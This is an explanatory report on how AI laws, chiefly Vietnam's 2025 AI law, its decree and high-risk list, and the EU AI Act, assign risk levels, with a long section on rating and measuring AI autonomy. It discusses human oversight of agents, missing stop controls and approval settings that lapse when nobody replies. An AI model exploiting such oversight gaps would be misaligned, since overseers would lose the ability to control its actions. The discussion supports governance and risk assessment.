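# Factors for determining an AI system's risk level: autonomy, scale, spread, and effects on rights, security and social safety

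## What an AI risk level is and which factors decide it

A risk level is a class that a law assigns to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and it determines the legal duties of the people who build, sell and use the system. These laws usually have three or four levels, with names such as low, medium and high. Regulators graded medical devices in much the same way before they applied the method to AI, and they require far more paperwork for a pacemaker than for a bandage.

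A risk level applies to an AI system rather than to the AI model inside it. The model is the trained component, such as a large language model, and the system is the product that a company builds around it for a particular use. A spelling checker and a tool that decides welfare claims may have different risk levels even if they use the same model. The company that puts the system on the market under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses it in its work is the deployer.

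Vietnam has one of the newest laws built on this idea. Its National Assembly (2025) passed Law No. 134/2025/QH15 on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Decree 142/2026, which sets out the details, went out for consultation on 9 February 2026 and came into force on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. The government released its official list of high-risk systems on 30 June, with 46 entries according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026).

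### What follows from a level

An outright ban, the heaviest measure in Vietnam's AI law, is separate from the risk levels. Under Article 7, in the English text on the government's news portal (VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), nobody may build or use a system to deceive or manipulate people systematically with simulated persons or events, causing serious harm. Nor may anyone build or use one to exploit the weaknesses of children, elderly people and other vulnerable groups in order to harm them or others. The article also forbids using a system to create or spread falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety, a term of Vietnamese law for the orderly and secure running of everyday life. Disabling the human controls that the law prescribes is forbidden too. These bans depend on purpose and conduct, so a system made to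 defraud pensioners is illegal even if it reaches only ten of them. An assessor therefore checks the bans before rating a system.

Before a high-risk system can go into service, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets Article 14, which covers risk management, the quality of training and operating data, technical records and logs, and a design that lets people oversee the system and step in. For some listed systems, an outside body that the state has registered or recognised must carry out the assessment. For the others, the provider may do it alone or hire such a body. Once the system is in service, the authorities inspect it periodically.

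Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must prepare a classification dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch. The notification is a self-declaration, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), and the ministry's online portal is meant to issue an identification code automatically. Low-risk systems need neither a dossier nor a notification. The law encourages their developers to publish basic information, and inspectors examine these systems after an incident or a complaint, or when safety requires it.

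Some duties apply at every risk level, including low risk. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on the audio, images and video their systems generate. Serious incidents must also be reported, and Tilleke & Gibbins gives the deadlines as 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for others.

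The provider sets the level itself, which is called self-classification. Article 6 of the decree, quoted in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* in the newspaper Lao Động, makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of the result. The classification carries over to the deployer. If the deployer then changes the system in a way that creates new or higher risks, it has to work with the provider to reclassify it. A provider that cannot work out the level may ask the ministry for guidance, and officials who find a wrong or dishonest classification can order a new one, demand more documents or suspend the system. The provider still makes the first judgement and saves money if the level is low, so it matters a good deal that the criteria are precise.

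### Risk as likelihood combined with severity

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with how severe the harm is. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

R = p × s

Here p is the probability that one use of the system causes the harm, and s is the harm's severity on some numerical scale. The expected harm of the whole deployment is N × p × s, where N is the number of uses. If a lending system handles 50,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses one in 100, the bank should expect 500 wrongful refusals a year.

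Risks are hard to compare when the harms differ in kind. If a wrongful refusal has a severity of 1, the risk per application is 0.01. A transport system that kills one passenger in every million trips has the same risk per use only if one death counts as much as 10,000 wrongful refusals. Few assessors would want to defend that ratio or any other, and neither the EU nor Vietnam wrote one into its statute.

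Vietnam's law defines eight terms in Article 3, but risk is not one of them. Article 9 classifies systems as high risk if they are "capable of causing significant harm" to life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people and organisations, national and public interests, or national security. This sets a threshold for severity, but the harm only has to be possible, not likely. The medium-risk category instead covers systems that may confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. All other systems are low risk.

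The three levels therefore depend on more than how much harm a system could do. A budgeting tool that could do modest damage to people's finances is rated low if it openly identifies itself as AI, while a chatbot that passes for a human is rated higher, even if the conversation is about gardening.

Nobody can observe p and s directly for a system that is not yet in use, so assessors rate properties that they can observe or at least estimate. A property of this kind is a factor. Six factors cover much of the ground:

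- Autonomy: how far a system decides and acts without a person approving, reviewing or able to stop it.
- Scale of impact: how many people, places or services a system affects, and how often.
- Capacity to spread: how readily an error, a harm or the system itself passes from one place of use to others.
- Effects on human rights.
- Effects on security, from the security of computer networks to that of the state.
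- Effects on social safety.

Autonomy mainly affects how likely harm is, since a loan officer who must approve each decision can catch a mistake before it takes effect. Scale and capacity to spread affect how many times the harm occurs. The effects on rights, security and social safety concern severity, which is how bad a harm is for those who suffer it, including how hard it is to undo.

### Naming uses or rating systems

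A legislature can assign risk levels by naming uses or by having someone rate each system against factors. An official list of high-risk uses, called a high-risk list, often lets a provider classify its product in minutes, and a competitor with the same product should get the same answer. But the list covers only uses that its drafters thought of. Rating against factors covers new uses from the first day and can distinguish a cautious deployment from a reckless one. However, it relies on vague words such as "significant", which are open to dispute, and under self-classification the provider is the first to interpret them.

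Vietnam uses both factors and a list to determine risk levels, but its legal texts are not fully consistent. Article 9 of the law gives factors, while Article 13 instructs the Prime Minister to issue a list. Article 6 of the decree then makes the list the only test for the high level. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reads the decree in the same way. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* gives the list but adds that a system is high-risk when it meets one or more of a set of criteria. Taken literally, that would make the list largely unnecessary, because one criterion is use in an essential sector, which would cover even a hospital's program for allocating parking spaces.

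Vietnam's Prime Minister's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contains the list, offers a way to reconcile the two readings. Its Article 2 determines high-risk systems by the criteria in Article 9 of the law and Article 8(1) of the decree, except for the systems that Article 8(2) excludes. The most natural interpretation is that the factors guide the officials who write the list, and the list binds the provider. An unlisted system that could cause significant harm still meets the law's definition but fails the decree's test, so its provider has good reason to ask the ministry for guidance before launch.

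Some entries on the list also depend on these factors. The entry on automatic credit decisions, for instance, applies only if the system makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves it, and the loan reaches an amount that the State Bank of Vietnam prescribes. A bank therefore has to know how autonomous its credit scoring system is to determine the system's risk level.

### The factors in the statutes

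Article 9(2) of Vietnam's law classifies systems by their "level of impact on human rights, safety, and security"; by sector of use, particularly essential sectors and those directly related to public interests; and by the scope of users and the scale of the impact. It does not list autonomy or capacity to spread. The omission of autonomy is a little odd, because Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its "various levels of autonomy" and Article 4 makes human oversight a basic principle of the law. Article 9(2) attaches no number or weight to any criterion and has no rule for a system that rates high on one and low on another.

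Article 8(1) of the decree fills part of the gap with three groups of criteria, according to Viet An Law's summary. The first group, on impact, covers possible damage to life, health, property, human rights, national and public interests or national security. It also includes the degree of automation, how much the system supports the final decision, and people's ability to supervise it and intervene. The second group concerns the field of use. The third covers the range of users, the size of the affected population and how closely the system is connected to critical technical infrastructure.

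Tilleke & Gibbins lists the same three groups but omits automation and human control. Two other documents suggest that Viet An Law's account is more complete. Many entries in the Prime Minister's list apply only where no competent person reviews or approves what the system does. In March, while the list was still a draft, VietnamPlus reported five criteria for drawing it up in *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, one of which was the degree of automation and the extent of human control.

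LuatVietnam's *The Ministry of Science and Technology to define high-risk AI categories* mentions systems that may fall outside the high-risk level, including internal company systems with no outside effects and systems that offer analysis, forecasts or recommendations for reference only. These exclusions follow a similar logic, since internal systems have little reach and advisory ones have little autonomy.

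Neither law firm reports a numerical threshold for any of the decree's criteria, but some individual entries in the list include one. For example, the entry on systems that allocate take-off and landing slots covers only international airports that handle more than five million passengers a year.

The EU's factors do the same job as Vietnam's. The EU AI Act also has a high-risk list, and the European Commission may add a use to it, within the areas that the list already covers, if the risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives the Commission eleven criteria for that judgement:

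- the system's intended purpose;
- how widely people use it or are likely to use it;
- the nature and amount of the data it processes;
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it;
- the harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about such harm;
- the possible extent of harm, including its intensity and its ability to affect many people or one group disproportionately;
- how far the affected people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot opt out;
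- any imbalance of power between them and the deployer, or other vulnerability;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
- the likely benefits of the system;
- the remedies and safeguards that existing EU law already provides.

None of the EU Act's eleven criteria includes a number. They cover the position of the affected person in much more detail than Vietnam's criteria do, including whether that person can refuse the system or undo its result. Vietnam's criteria include national security, which the EU Act leaves to its member states. Vietnam's law excludes systems that serve only defence, security or cipher purposes, but it covers civilian systems that could damage national security.

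| Factor | Vietnam, Article 9(2) of the law | Vietnam, Article 8(1) of the decree | EU, Article 7(2) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No | Yes: automation, support for final decisions, human ability to intervene | Yes: autonomy, human override |
| Scale of impact | Yes: scope of users, scale of impact | Yes: range of users, size of affected population | Yes: extent of use, number of people harmed |
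| Capacity to spread | No | In part: connection to critical infrastructure | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, as fundamental rights |
| Security | Yes | Yes, as national security | No |
| Social safety | In part, as "safety" | In part, as public interests | In part, as health and safety |
| Factors with a number attached | None | None in the law firms' summaries | None |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on naming uses. It classes a system as "high-impact" if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in a field the Act names, such as energy, health care, hiring or loan screening. Brazil's Bill 2338, as introduced in the Senate in 2023, combines a list of uses with factors for updating it. The bill describes scale in more detail than Vietnam or the EU does, as the number of people affected, the geographic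 extent, and the duration and frequency of use.

### What the six factors take in and leave out

The six factors combine items from lists like these. The closest official set, reported by VietnamPlus, covers impact on human rights and legitimate interests; safety, security and public welfare; sector and context of use; automation and human control; and scale. The six factors separate security from social safety, leave out the sector and add capacity to spread.

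Sector is not a separate factor because it is more a proxy for harm than a harm in itself. Health care is a sensitive field because mistakes there can injure people, and an assessor who rates effects on rights and safety directly will flag a hospital's diagnostic tool but not its parking program. The EU's criterion of reversibility is not listed separately either, because it is part of severity. The six factors do omit benefits, which the Commission must consider. They cover only what could go wrong, so a high rating does not by itself show that society would be better off without the system.

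Capacity to spread is a useful factor because user numbers don't capture faults that several systems share. Suppose two banks, each with 10,000 borrowers, buy lending systems from different providers who built on the same model. Each provider classifies its own system and counts 10,000 people. A fault in the shared model would affect all 20,000 at once, but neither classification would show it. The EU addresses this kind of danger in a separate part of its Act, on general-purpose AI models, which defines systemic risk to include harm that can spread at scale along the chain of companies using a model. Vietnam's decree applies risk levels to a model only as a component of a specific system, so its classification has no obvious place for a danger that arises from many systems sharing one model.

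## Describing the system before rating it

An assessor begins by writing down what the system is, what it is for, whom it affects and what it can do on its own. Two assessors who start from different descriptions will probably reach different ratings, even if they agree on every factor. In Vietnam, the description also determines whether the system matches an entry on the official high-risk list.

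### The system and its components

A risk level applies to a whole system, though people may be inclined to rate only the model because that is what the supplier delivered and documented. Suppose a software company sells a bank a model that turns each loan application into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank adds a rule that automatically sends a refusal letter to everyone who scores below 0.6. The model, the cut-off and the refusal letter make up the system, which makes final decisions about credit. The company's engineers might still call the model low-risk because a score alone refuses nobody a loan. They would have been right if the bank had used the score only to choose who receives a brochure.

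People also make the opposite mistake of overrating a system's risk because its model is very capable. A firm that uses a language model to correct the grammar of internal memos does not have a high-risk system just because the same model could help someone write malware.

An assessor can find where a system ends by following one case from the input data to the resulting change in somebody's life, and including everything along the way that the provider or deployer controls.

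### Intended purpose and foreseeable uses

The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour.

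In Vietnam, classification starts from the purpose the provider declares. This gives providers a reason to declare a narrow purpose, which may keep the risk level low and leaves the deployer to reopen the question if it uses the system for something else. An assessor can correct for this by listing other likely uses. For example, bank staff who see a credit score may also use it to set credit card limits, decide which debtors to chase first, or screen job applicants. Each use affects different people in different ways, so each needs its own rating. The list can reasonably stop at uses that the product allows without modification and that a customer would have an ordinary reason to want.

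### People affected who are not users

Article 2 of the decree covers "affected persons" as well as users, according to Viet An Law. Some systems with serious effects have very few users. A few controllers may operate an automatic traffic-signal system, but it affects everyone on the road. Bank staff use a lending system that applicants may never see. Refusing a loan can also affect the applicant's family or employees.

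According to Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of the decree, the classification dossier must describe "affected users". A provider that read this literally as people with a login would leave out nearly everyone a lending system can harm.

### Agents connected to outside tools

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, such as an email account or a database. The agent's provider often did not supply that software. Suppose a bank buys an agent that drafts letters and then connects the agent to the bank's payment system. The agent can now create and approve transfers. If the transfers are large and nobody reviews them first, the combination meets the conditions for an entry on Vietnam's high-risk list, although neither the agent's provider nor the supplier of the payment software sold a high-risk system.

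The deployer's duty to reclassify a changed system covers this kind of integration. Viet An Law warns that the duty can also apply to start-ups that build products on another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

These rules work best when integration happens once, on a known date. They fit agents less well, because a deployer may connect new tools every week and individual employees may add their own. The provider of a general-purpose agent with thousands of business customers cannot easily review each customer's connections. A useful description therefore lists every tool the agent can access and notes whether the agent can only read information or can also send messages, make payments, and change or delete data. The assessor should rate what these permissions allow, even if the agent has never used some of them. Any new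 permission to act is a reason to review the classification.

### Checking the official list

The next step is to compare the description with Decision 33/2026, the high-risk list that Vietnam's Prime Minister issued under the law and Decree 142. The list took effect on 15 August 2026 and contains 46 systems in six sectors.

| Sector | Entries | Entries that apply only if a human check is missing |
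|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 27 |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | 3 |
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 2 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 33 |

The coverage is uneven. Aviation accounts for 25 of the transport entries, more than half of the whole list, and hiring and insurance have none. A program that automatically rejects job applicants is therefore not high-risk under the Vietnamese decree's test, whereas the EU and South Korea name hiring as a sensitive use.

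A high-risk listing brings strict liability as well as a conformity assessment, so the provider must pay for damage even if it followed every rule, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Some foreign providers also need a local presence.

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it belongs to a listed sector and fits the description and conditions of a particular entry. Assessors need to check whether an entry requires all of its conditions or just one. The entry on automatic credit decisions has three conditions, and a system must meet all of them. The entry on automated driving has two, and meeting either is enough. The first covers vehicles that need no continuous human supervision. The second covers systems whose decisions directly determine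 how the vehicle moves and may affect safety, which seems to include some driver-assistance systems even when the driver is paying attention.

Most entries on the list are defined partly by automation. The entry on allocating airport slots, for example, excludes software that only makes recommendations. An airport or a bank can therefore take many systems off the list by having a person approve each decision. This does not work in education, where the entry on automatic examinations has no exception for teachers who check the marks. Article 1 of the decision requires that people remain able to supervise, control and intervene in every system, so a listed system may act without prior approval only if someone can stop it.

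The assessor then checks the exclusions in Article 8(2) of Decree 142. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, systems that may be excluded from the high or medium level include internal-use systems, office-support tools, technical editing, some back-end processing, and creative uses such as games and films. Some exclusions have limits. In Viet An Law's account of the medium level, an editing tool is excluded only if it creates no new content and does not alter the subject's identity.

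"Internal use" is the exclusion most open to abuse. A lending system may run entirely on a bank's own computers, and applicants may never use it, but its refusals affect people outside the bank. According to LuatVietnam, the exclusion covers only internal systems with no outside effects, so the lending system would not qualify.

The description should also record when the system went into operation. Listed systems that were running before 15 August 2026 must comply by 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and by 1 March 2027 in other sectors. The March deadline also applies to any listed system that starts operating within six months after 15 August 2026. A bank that launched its system in July 2026 therefore has a deadline six months later than one that launched in September.

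### The State Bank's thresholds

Both banking entries apply only above an amount that the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, sets. In August 2026 it presented a draft with three risk levels for AI in banking. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026) reported the amounts at which an automated decision would be high-risk:

| Automated decision | High-risk band in the August draft |
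|---|---|
| Payment by an individual | VND10 million (US$380) to under VND100 million |
| Payment by a company | VND50 million to under VND500 million |
| Loan from a people's credit fund | VND50 million to under VND200 million |
| Loan from another credit institution | VND50 million (US$1,900) to under VND400 million |

A person would have to approve decisions above these bands. The draft therefore combined a risk level with a limit on automation. It referred banks to the AI law and Decree 142 for the medium and low levels, according to Vietstock's *Central bank enhances oversight of AI in banking operations* (2026). It also required an emergency shutdown mechanism and a monitoring board with the power to halt AI decisions.

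The State Bank has since issued rules that classify automated transactions for individual customers as high-risk above VND10 million each or VND20 million a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026). The $3,800 in that headline matches the upper limit in the August draft, not this threshold. The daily limit makes it harder to avoid the high-risk classification by splitting one payment into several small ones.

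A threshold on the size of each loan ignores the number of loans. Under the August draft, a lender's system could automatically decide a million applications for VND40 million each without being classed as high-risk. Being wrongly refused that amount could also matter more to a poor household than being refused ten times as much would to a wealthy one.

### Who classifies, and when to do it again

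Providers classify their own systems, and a deployer can rely on that classification if it uses the system as announced. The Ministry of Science and Technology is to offer an optional electronic tool to help with classification.

According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the dossier for a medium-risk or high-risk system covers:

- the system and its intended purpose;
- the context in which deployers will use it;
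- the affected users;
- the main input data;
- the measures for managing risk.

Providers generally do not have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. If the system uses personal data, a data protection impact assessment can replace the dossier or form part of it. This saves work, but an assessment of privacy alone may largely miss risks such as wrongful refusals or physical danger, so the provider should check that it covers the other risks too.

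The provider must review a system's classification after a significant change in the system's risks, after a serious incident that reveals a higher risk than expected, or when new regulations or the authorities require it. Changes made by the deployer can also reopen the classification, as in the case of the agent. According to VCI Legal, significant changes to a high-risk system's functions or data sources also require a new conformity assessment.

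Banks may not be able to rely on a provider's classification so easily. The State Bank's earlier draft, which Baker McKenzie (2026) summarised in April, required banks to complete classification dossiers themselves before deployment and held them fully responsible for AI they bought from others. This makes sense for lending because the bank chooses the cut-off score and decides which cases its staff review.

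### The loan system and the rating scale

A single invented example, the loan system, can show how each of the six factors works. A software company built it on another developer's model and sold it to a bank, so the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system scores applications for personal loans and approves or refuses them. Its description contains these figures:

- 400,000 people apply each year, of whom 300,000 are creditworthy, meaning that they would repay.
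- The system wrongly refuses 2% of the creditworthy applicants, or 6,000 people a year.
- It decides 92% of all cases, or 368,000 a year, with no human review.
- Two other lenders use the same underlying model.

A real bank would struggle to obtain the second figure, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate the error rate, for instance by having experienced loan officers re-examine a sample of refusals.

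If the loans are also large enough to reach the State Bank's threshold, the loan system meets all three conditions of the credit entry and is high-risk in Vietnam, however an assessor rates its factors. Rating them is still worthwhile. The bank could take the system off the list by making a credit officer approve every decision or by using it only for smaller loans, and the ratings would show how much risk either change removed.

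Each factor receives a rating from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). This scale is illustrative and not prescribed by any law. It has four points so that an undecided assessor cannot choose a middle rating. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

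## Rating the system's autonomy

Autonomy, the first of the six factors, covers four properties that can vary separately:

- Influence: how much the system's output shapes the decision.
- Approval: whether a person approves each action before it takes effect.
- Unattended operation: how long the system acts with nobody watching, and over how many accounts, tools or places.
- Intervention: whether a person can stop or reverse an action in time to prevent the harm.

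A credit score that loan officers always follow strongly influences lending decisions, even if an officer signs every refusal. A program that controls a building's heating may run unattended all winter, but anyone who feels cold can override it. A trader who approves a sale of shares may be unable to undo it a second later.

### Evidence in logs, permissions and design documents

An assessor can find evidence of all four properties in records that most organisations already keep.

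| Property | Logs | Permissions | Design documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | How often the final decision differs from the output | Whether staff can enter a different decision | What else staff see when they decide |
| Approval | Who approved each action and how long they took | Which actions the software blocks until someone approves | What happens if nobody answers a request |
| Unattended operation | Time and number of actions between human inputs | Which accounts, tools and data the system can change | Events or schedules that start the system |
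| Intervention | Time from alarm to halt in incidents and drills | Who can halt the system, including at night | How staff can undo each kind of action |

Influence is the hardest of these to measure from a log. If officers depart from the score in only 1% of cases, the score may be very accurate, or the officers may have stopped thinking about it. A bank can find out which by hiding the score for a random sample of applications and comparing the officers' decisions with the decisions they make when they see the score.

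Timestamps are more useful for assessing approval. An officer who approves 300 refusals in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too little time to review the file.

Intervention works only if people can notice a problem and stop or reverse it before the harm occurs. A bank that discovers wrongful loan refusals in a quarterly audit can reopen them all, but by then some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

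### The main scales

In 1978, long before any AI law, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea work. At level 1 the person does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers many options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides and acts without any human input.

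This scale describes human approval well but leaves out how long the system runs and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also gives a single rating to a process that may have several stages. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this second problem in 2000 by rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a tool that reads X-rays may be highly automated in analysis but have no part in treatment.

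The best-known scale is probably SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard's levels depend on the conditions in which the system can drive, who performs the driving task and who takes over when something fails. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, at level 3 the driver must be ready to take over on request, and at level 4 the car can bring itself to safety within its permitted conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. The standard's attention to conditions and takeover is useful elsewhere, but its levels assume one continuous task with a driver's seat. They don't cover advice that a person may follow or ignore, which is what most office systems produce. They also require the driver to take over without showing that a driver who has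 been reading for an hour can do it.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines seven levels of automation, from 0 (no automation) to 6 (autonomy). Only a system that can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control counts as autonomous. By that definition, almost every commercial product is automated rather than autonomous, including a system that refuses loans without supervision. The middle levels distinguish a system that performs parts of its mission alone from one that performs all of it, but they don't measure how strongly a system's advice influences a human decision.

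The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems has four levels of "action autonomy": the system cannot act on its output, acts if a person agrees, acts unless a person vetoes, or acts with no human involvement. These levels are easy to apply and are the closest match to the criteria in Vietnam's high-risk list. However, a system counts as subject to a veto even if the veto exists only on paper, and a system that acts alone for one second is put at the same level as one that does so for a month.

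These scales mostly describe what the machine does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead describe what is left for the user to do:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and consults the user about preferences and expertise.
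- Level 4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it is blocked or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise affect the work.

The levels are designed to measure autonomy separately from agency, the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can use only a calculator may run at level 5 and be harmless, while a level 3 agent with access to a company's payment system could do far more damage. An assessor who uses these levels therefore also has to check each agent's permissions.

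The levels also leave out affected people who are not users. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In lending, that may be the applicant, who cannot steer the system or switch it off.

The loan system shows how differently the scales would grade one product.

| Scale | Levels | Loan system, for cases it decides alone | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 to 10 | 7 or 8, depending on what it reports to staff | Duration, reversal |
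| SAE J3016 | 0 to 5 | Does not apply | Advice to a human decision-maker |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 0 to 6 | 4, because it performs part of its mission alone | Influence on human decisions |
| OECD framework | 4 levels | Highest | Duration, quality of the veto |
| User's role | 1 to 5 | 4 or 5, depending on whether it refers cases to staff | Permissions, affected people who are not users |

A system's autonomy level can change with its task and setting. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a scheme in which the same AI system can receive different levels depending on the authority a task requires and the restrictions around it. The loan system would therefore need one level for the cases it decides alone and another for those that officers review.

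### Attempts to measure autonomy

Researchers have tried to measure autonomy by reading an agent's code, by studying what its developer publishes and by analysing records of its use.

Cihon and colleagues read code, which avoids the cost and danger of running an agent. They took ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

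- the actions it can take;
- the environment it runs in;
- how fixed the sequence of steps is;
- how often it consults a person;
- how well a user can see what it is doing.

Eight of the ten applications received the highest score for actions, which means they could run arbitrary code. Seven received the highest score for working without consulting a person, although one of these, Dream Team, had a component that required human input.

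The three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that a reader of the code may overlook. The low agreement on actions matters because the range of possible actions largely determines how much harm an agent can do. Human approval can also be hard to judge from code, which doesn't show whether the person who answers a request has read it. Even a setting that asks for approval may not require it. AutoGen can make an agent seek human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent continues after a delay when nobody answers.

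*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and grades them on the user-role levels, based on public documentation and correspondence with developers. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Agents on business platforms often worked at levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them, although their human designers had controlled every step of the setup. On HubSpot's platform, for instance, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval.

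Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four had none even though they acted autonomously, and some business platforms let a customer stop only all agents at once. For 12 agents, they found either no monitoring of use or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. They did not test the products, so undocumented stop controls could exist. The 30 agents do not represent AI products in general, because a product had to reach at least level 2 to be included.

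Records of use can show what people actually let agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action such as running a program or sending a message. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic attributes part of it to users' growing trust.

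Among the customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for highly complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest.

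Nearly half of these calls concerned software engineering, where a developer can test the result before releasing it. A bank should not assume that its own staff supervise lending software in the same way. It can check this directly in its logs, which are better evidence than code or documentation for a system already in use.

### Ability to work alone and permission to do so

The most widely quoted figures on AI autonomy measure ability. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, human experts first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and their times serve as the measure of difficulty. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. It has roughly this form:

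p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, b is how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the probability is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on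 Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

The horizons depend a good deal on method. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Everyday work may also be harder than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's results with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, at an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

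METR points out that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that a model often finishes in a fraction of the time a human needs. These numbers therefore don't show how long a model may run without supervision. A 50% success rate is also too low for any bank to let a system refuse loans.

Autonomy also depends on permission, which the people who build and deploy a system decide. A model that could do a week's work alone has little autonomy if the software blocks every action until someone approves it. The reverse case is more common in lending. A bank that connected a simple scoring formula from the 1990s to an automatic refusal letter gave the formula a great deal of autonomy.

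Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person helps a little more in each round until it does, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. A deployer could use the result to judge how much supervision an agent needs. But the result depends on the chosen success rate, and the test does not measure how much supervision the agent gets after a customer has changed the settings.

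A system's ability still matters, because people tend to supervise a capable system less. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, but after 750 sessions users did so more than 40% of the time. An assessor should therefore expect a system's autonomy to increase after launch, even if the provider changes nothing.

### Whether human review lowers risk

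Every scale in use rates a system as less autonomous when a person reviews its output, and many laws, including Vietnam's, treat such a system as less risky. Both approaches assume that reviewers catch errors.

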